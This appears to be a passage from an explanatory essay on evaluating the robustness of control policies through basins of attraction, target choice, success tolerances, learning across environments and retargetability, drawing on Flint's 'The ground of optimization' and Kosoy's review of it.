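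The likely direction of disturbances matters too. Heim and Spröwitz recommend choosing a gait near the centre of the robust states if disturbances are symmetrical, and leaving a larger margin on one side if disturbances in that direction are more common. For example, a change in ground height between steps alters a runner's height but not its forward speed, so the margin in height matters most.

The lopsided motor's margin depends on the target state. Its basin is (−0.8, 1.6), so holding the state at zero leaves 0.8 units to the nearest edge. If the task allows the policy to hold the state at 0.4 instead, the margin grows to 1.2 on both sides, while the basin and the size ratio stay the same.

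Reporting several numbers addresses these problems: the basin share under a stated distribution, the smallest jump known to cause failure, the typical return time, and the success rate under the pushes the machine is likely to meet. These measures may rank policies differently, and a single score would hide such trade-offs. For example, the high-gain policy returns faster and resists pushes better but tolerates less delay, so the low-gain policy may be the better choice on a robot with slow sensors.

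### Choosing the target

A looser target can enlarge the basin while lowering the size ratio. Suppose a robot settles into either a standing or a kneeling posture. Standing postures make up 1% of the sampled states, and their basin fills 30%. Kneeling postures make up 4%, and their basin fills 50%. If only standing counts as success, the size ratio is log₂(30/1), or 4.9 bits. If kneeling counts as well, the same robot's basin share rises from 30% to 80%, but its size ratio falls to log₂(80/5), or 4 bits.

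Yudkowsky's expected score instead rises from 2.0 to 3.5 bits, with a uniform default over the same states, because the robot now succeeds much more often. An evaluator who chose the target after seeing the results could therefore make the robot look better or worse on either measure, so the target has to be set by the task before the first run.

A target set also does not capture degrees of success. In the one-dimensional example, a policy that settles at 0.051 fails completely, while one that settles at 0.049 does as well as one that settles at zero. Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the review beneath Flint's essay, considers a utility function more natural for agents because it distinguishes many levels of success. An example in *The ground of optimization* also suggests that success can come in degrees. A person is working to make money, and Flint notes that the target, a high bank balance, has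 no upper limit.

Ranking the states from best to worst isn't always enough to compare policies. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers policies with random outcomes. Suppose one policy reaches the best state in half of its runs and the third best in the rest, while another reaches the second best in 90% of its runs and the fourth best in the rest. If the four states are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the second policy is better, with an average of 8.1 against 5.5. If they are worth 10, 3, 2 and 0, the ranking of the states is the same, but the first policy is better, with an average of 6 against 2.7.

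Flint was wary of utility functions because, for any system, one can find a function that rises along its trajectory. This is less of a problem for a policy with a known task, because the task can supply the function in advance. A simpler remedy is to report the success rate at several tolerances. In the one-dimensional example with runs of 3 time units, 37.6% of starts end within 0.05 of zero and 48.8% end within 0.5, so about 11% miss the strict target but come fairly close.

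### One environment or many

Kosoy mainly criticizes Flint's definition for leaving out learning. She describes agency as optimization plus learning. In her view, an agent can steer a class of environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Measuring one basin in one environment can't show this ability, because the policy may just contain the right rule for that environment.

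Suppose someone may have connected the motor in the one-dimensional example backwards. With normal wiring, the policy u = −2x has the basin (−1, 1). With reversed wiring, it pushes the state away from zero and has no basin. A second policy starts by pushing at full force for 0.1 time units as if the wiring were normal, measures which way the state moves, and reverses its later actions if necessary. Its basin is (−1, 1) with normal wiring and (−0.81, 0.81) with reversed wiring.

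An evaluator who tests only normal wiring would give both policies the same score. If the two wirings are equally likely, the fixed policy succeeds from 25% of starts in [−2, 2] and the learning policy from 45%.

The natural reply to Kosoy is to draw the environment at random along with the start state. This treats the wiring as a state variable that never changes, which fits Flint's convention that a state describes the whole physical system. The result measures how widely a policy succeeds, but only within the chosen class of environments. It doesn't prove that the policy learns, because a fixed rule with a high gain can also control a range of plants.

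Kosoy raised the point because it bears on AI risk. She argues that without learning as a criterion, the same category would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. Flint deliberately makes optimizing systems a wider class than goal-directed agents. He counts a tree as an optimizing system, since it can regrow even after someone cuts through the trunk, but not as a goal-directed agent. Kosoy objects that trees are not AI systems and asks for an AI system that optimizes without being an agent. A trained pole balancer with fixed weights and no memory seems to qualify, because it brings the pole upright from many starting states but could never learn that someone had swapped the wires.

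Flint offers another property, retargetability, that separates a robot from a ball in a valley. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target while leaving it equally robust. A robot that stores its destination in memory is retargetable because changing a few memory cells sends it somewhere else, but a ball in a valley is not. A tree lies in between, since giving its leaves a different shape would mean altering the genetic code in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that retargetability may point to a concept similar to that of an agent.

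An evaluator can test for this by changing the stored goal and measuring the basin again. In the one-dimensional example, the rule u = g − 2x, clipped at ±1, brings the state to g for any g between −1 and 1. The basin is (−1, 1) every time, so changing only g moves the target without shrinking the basin.
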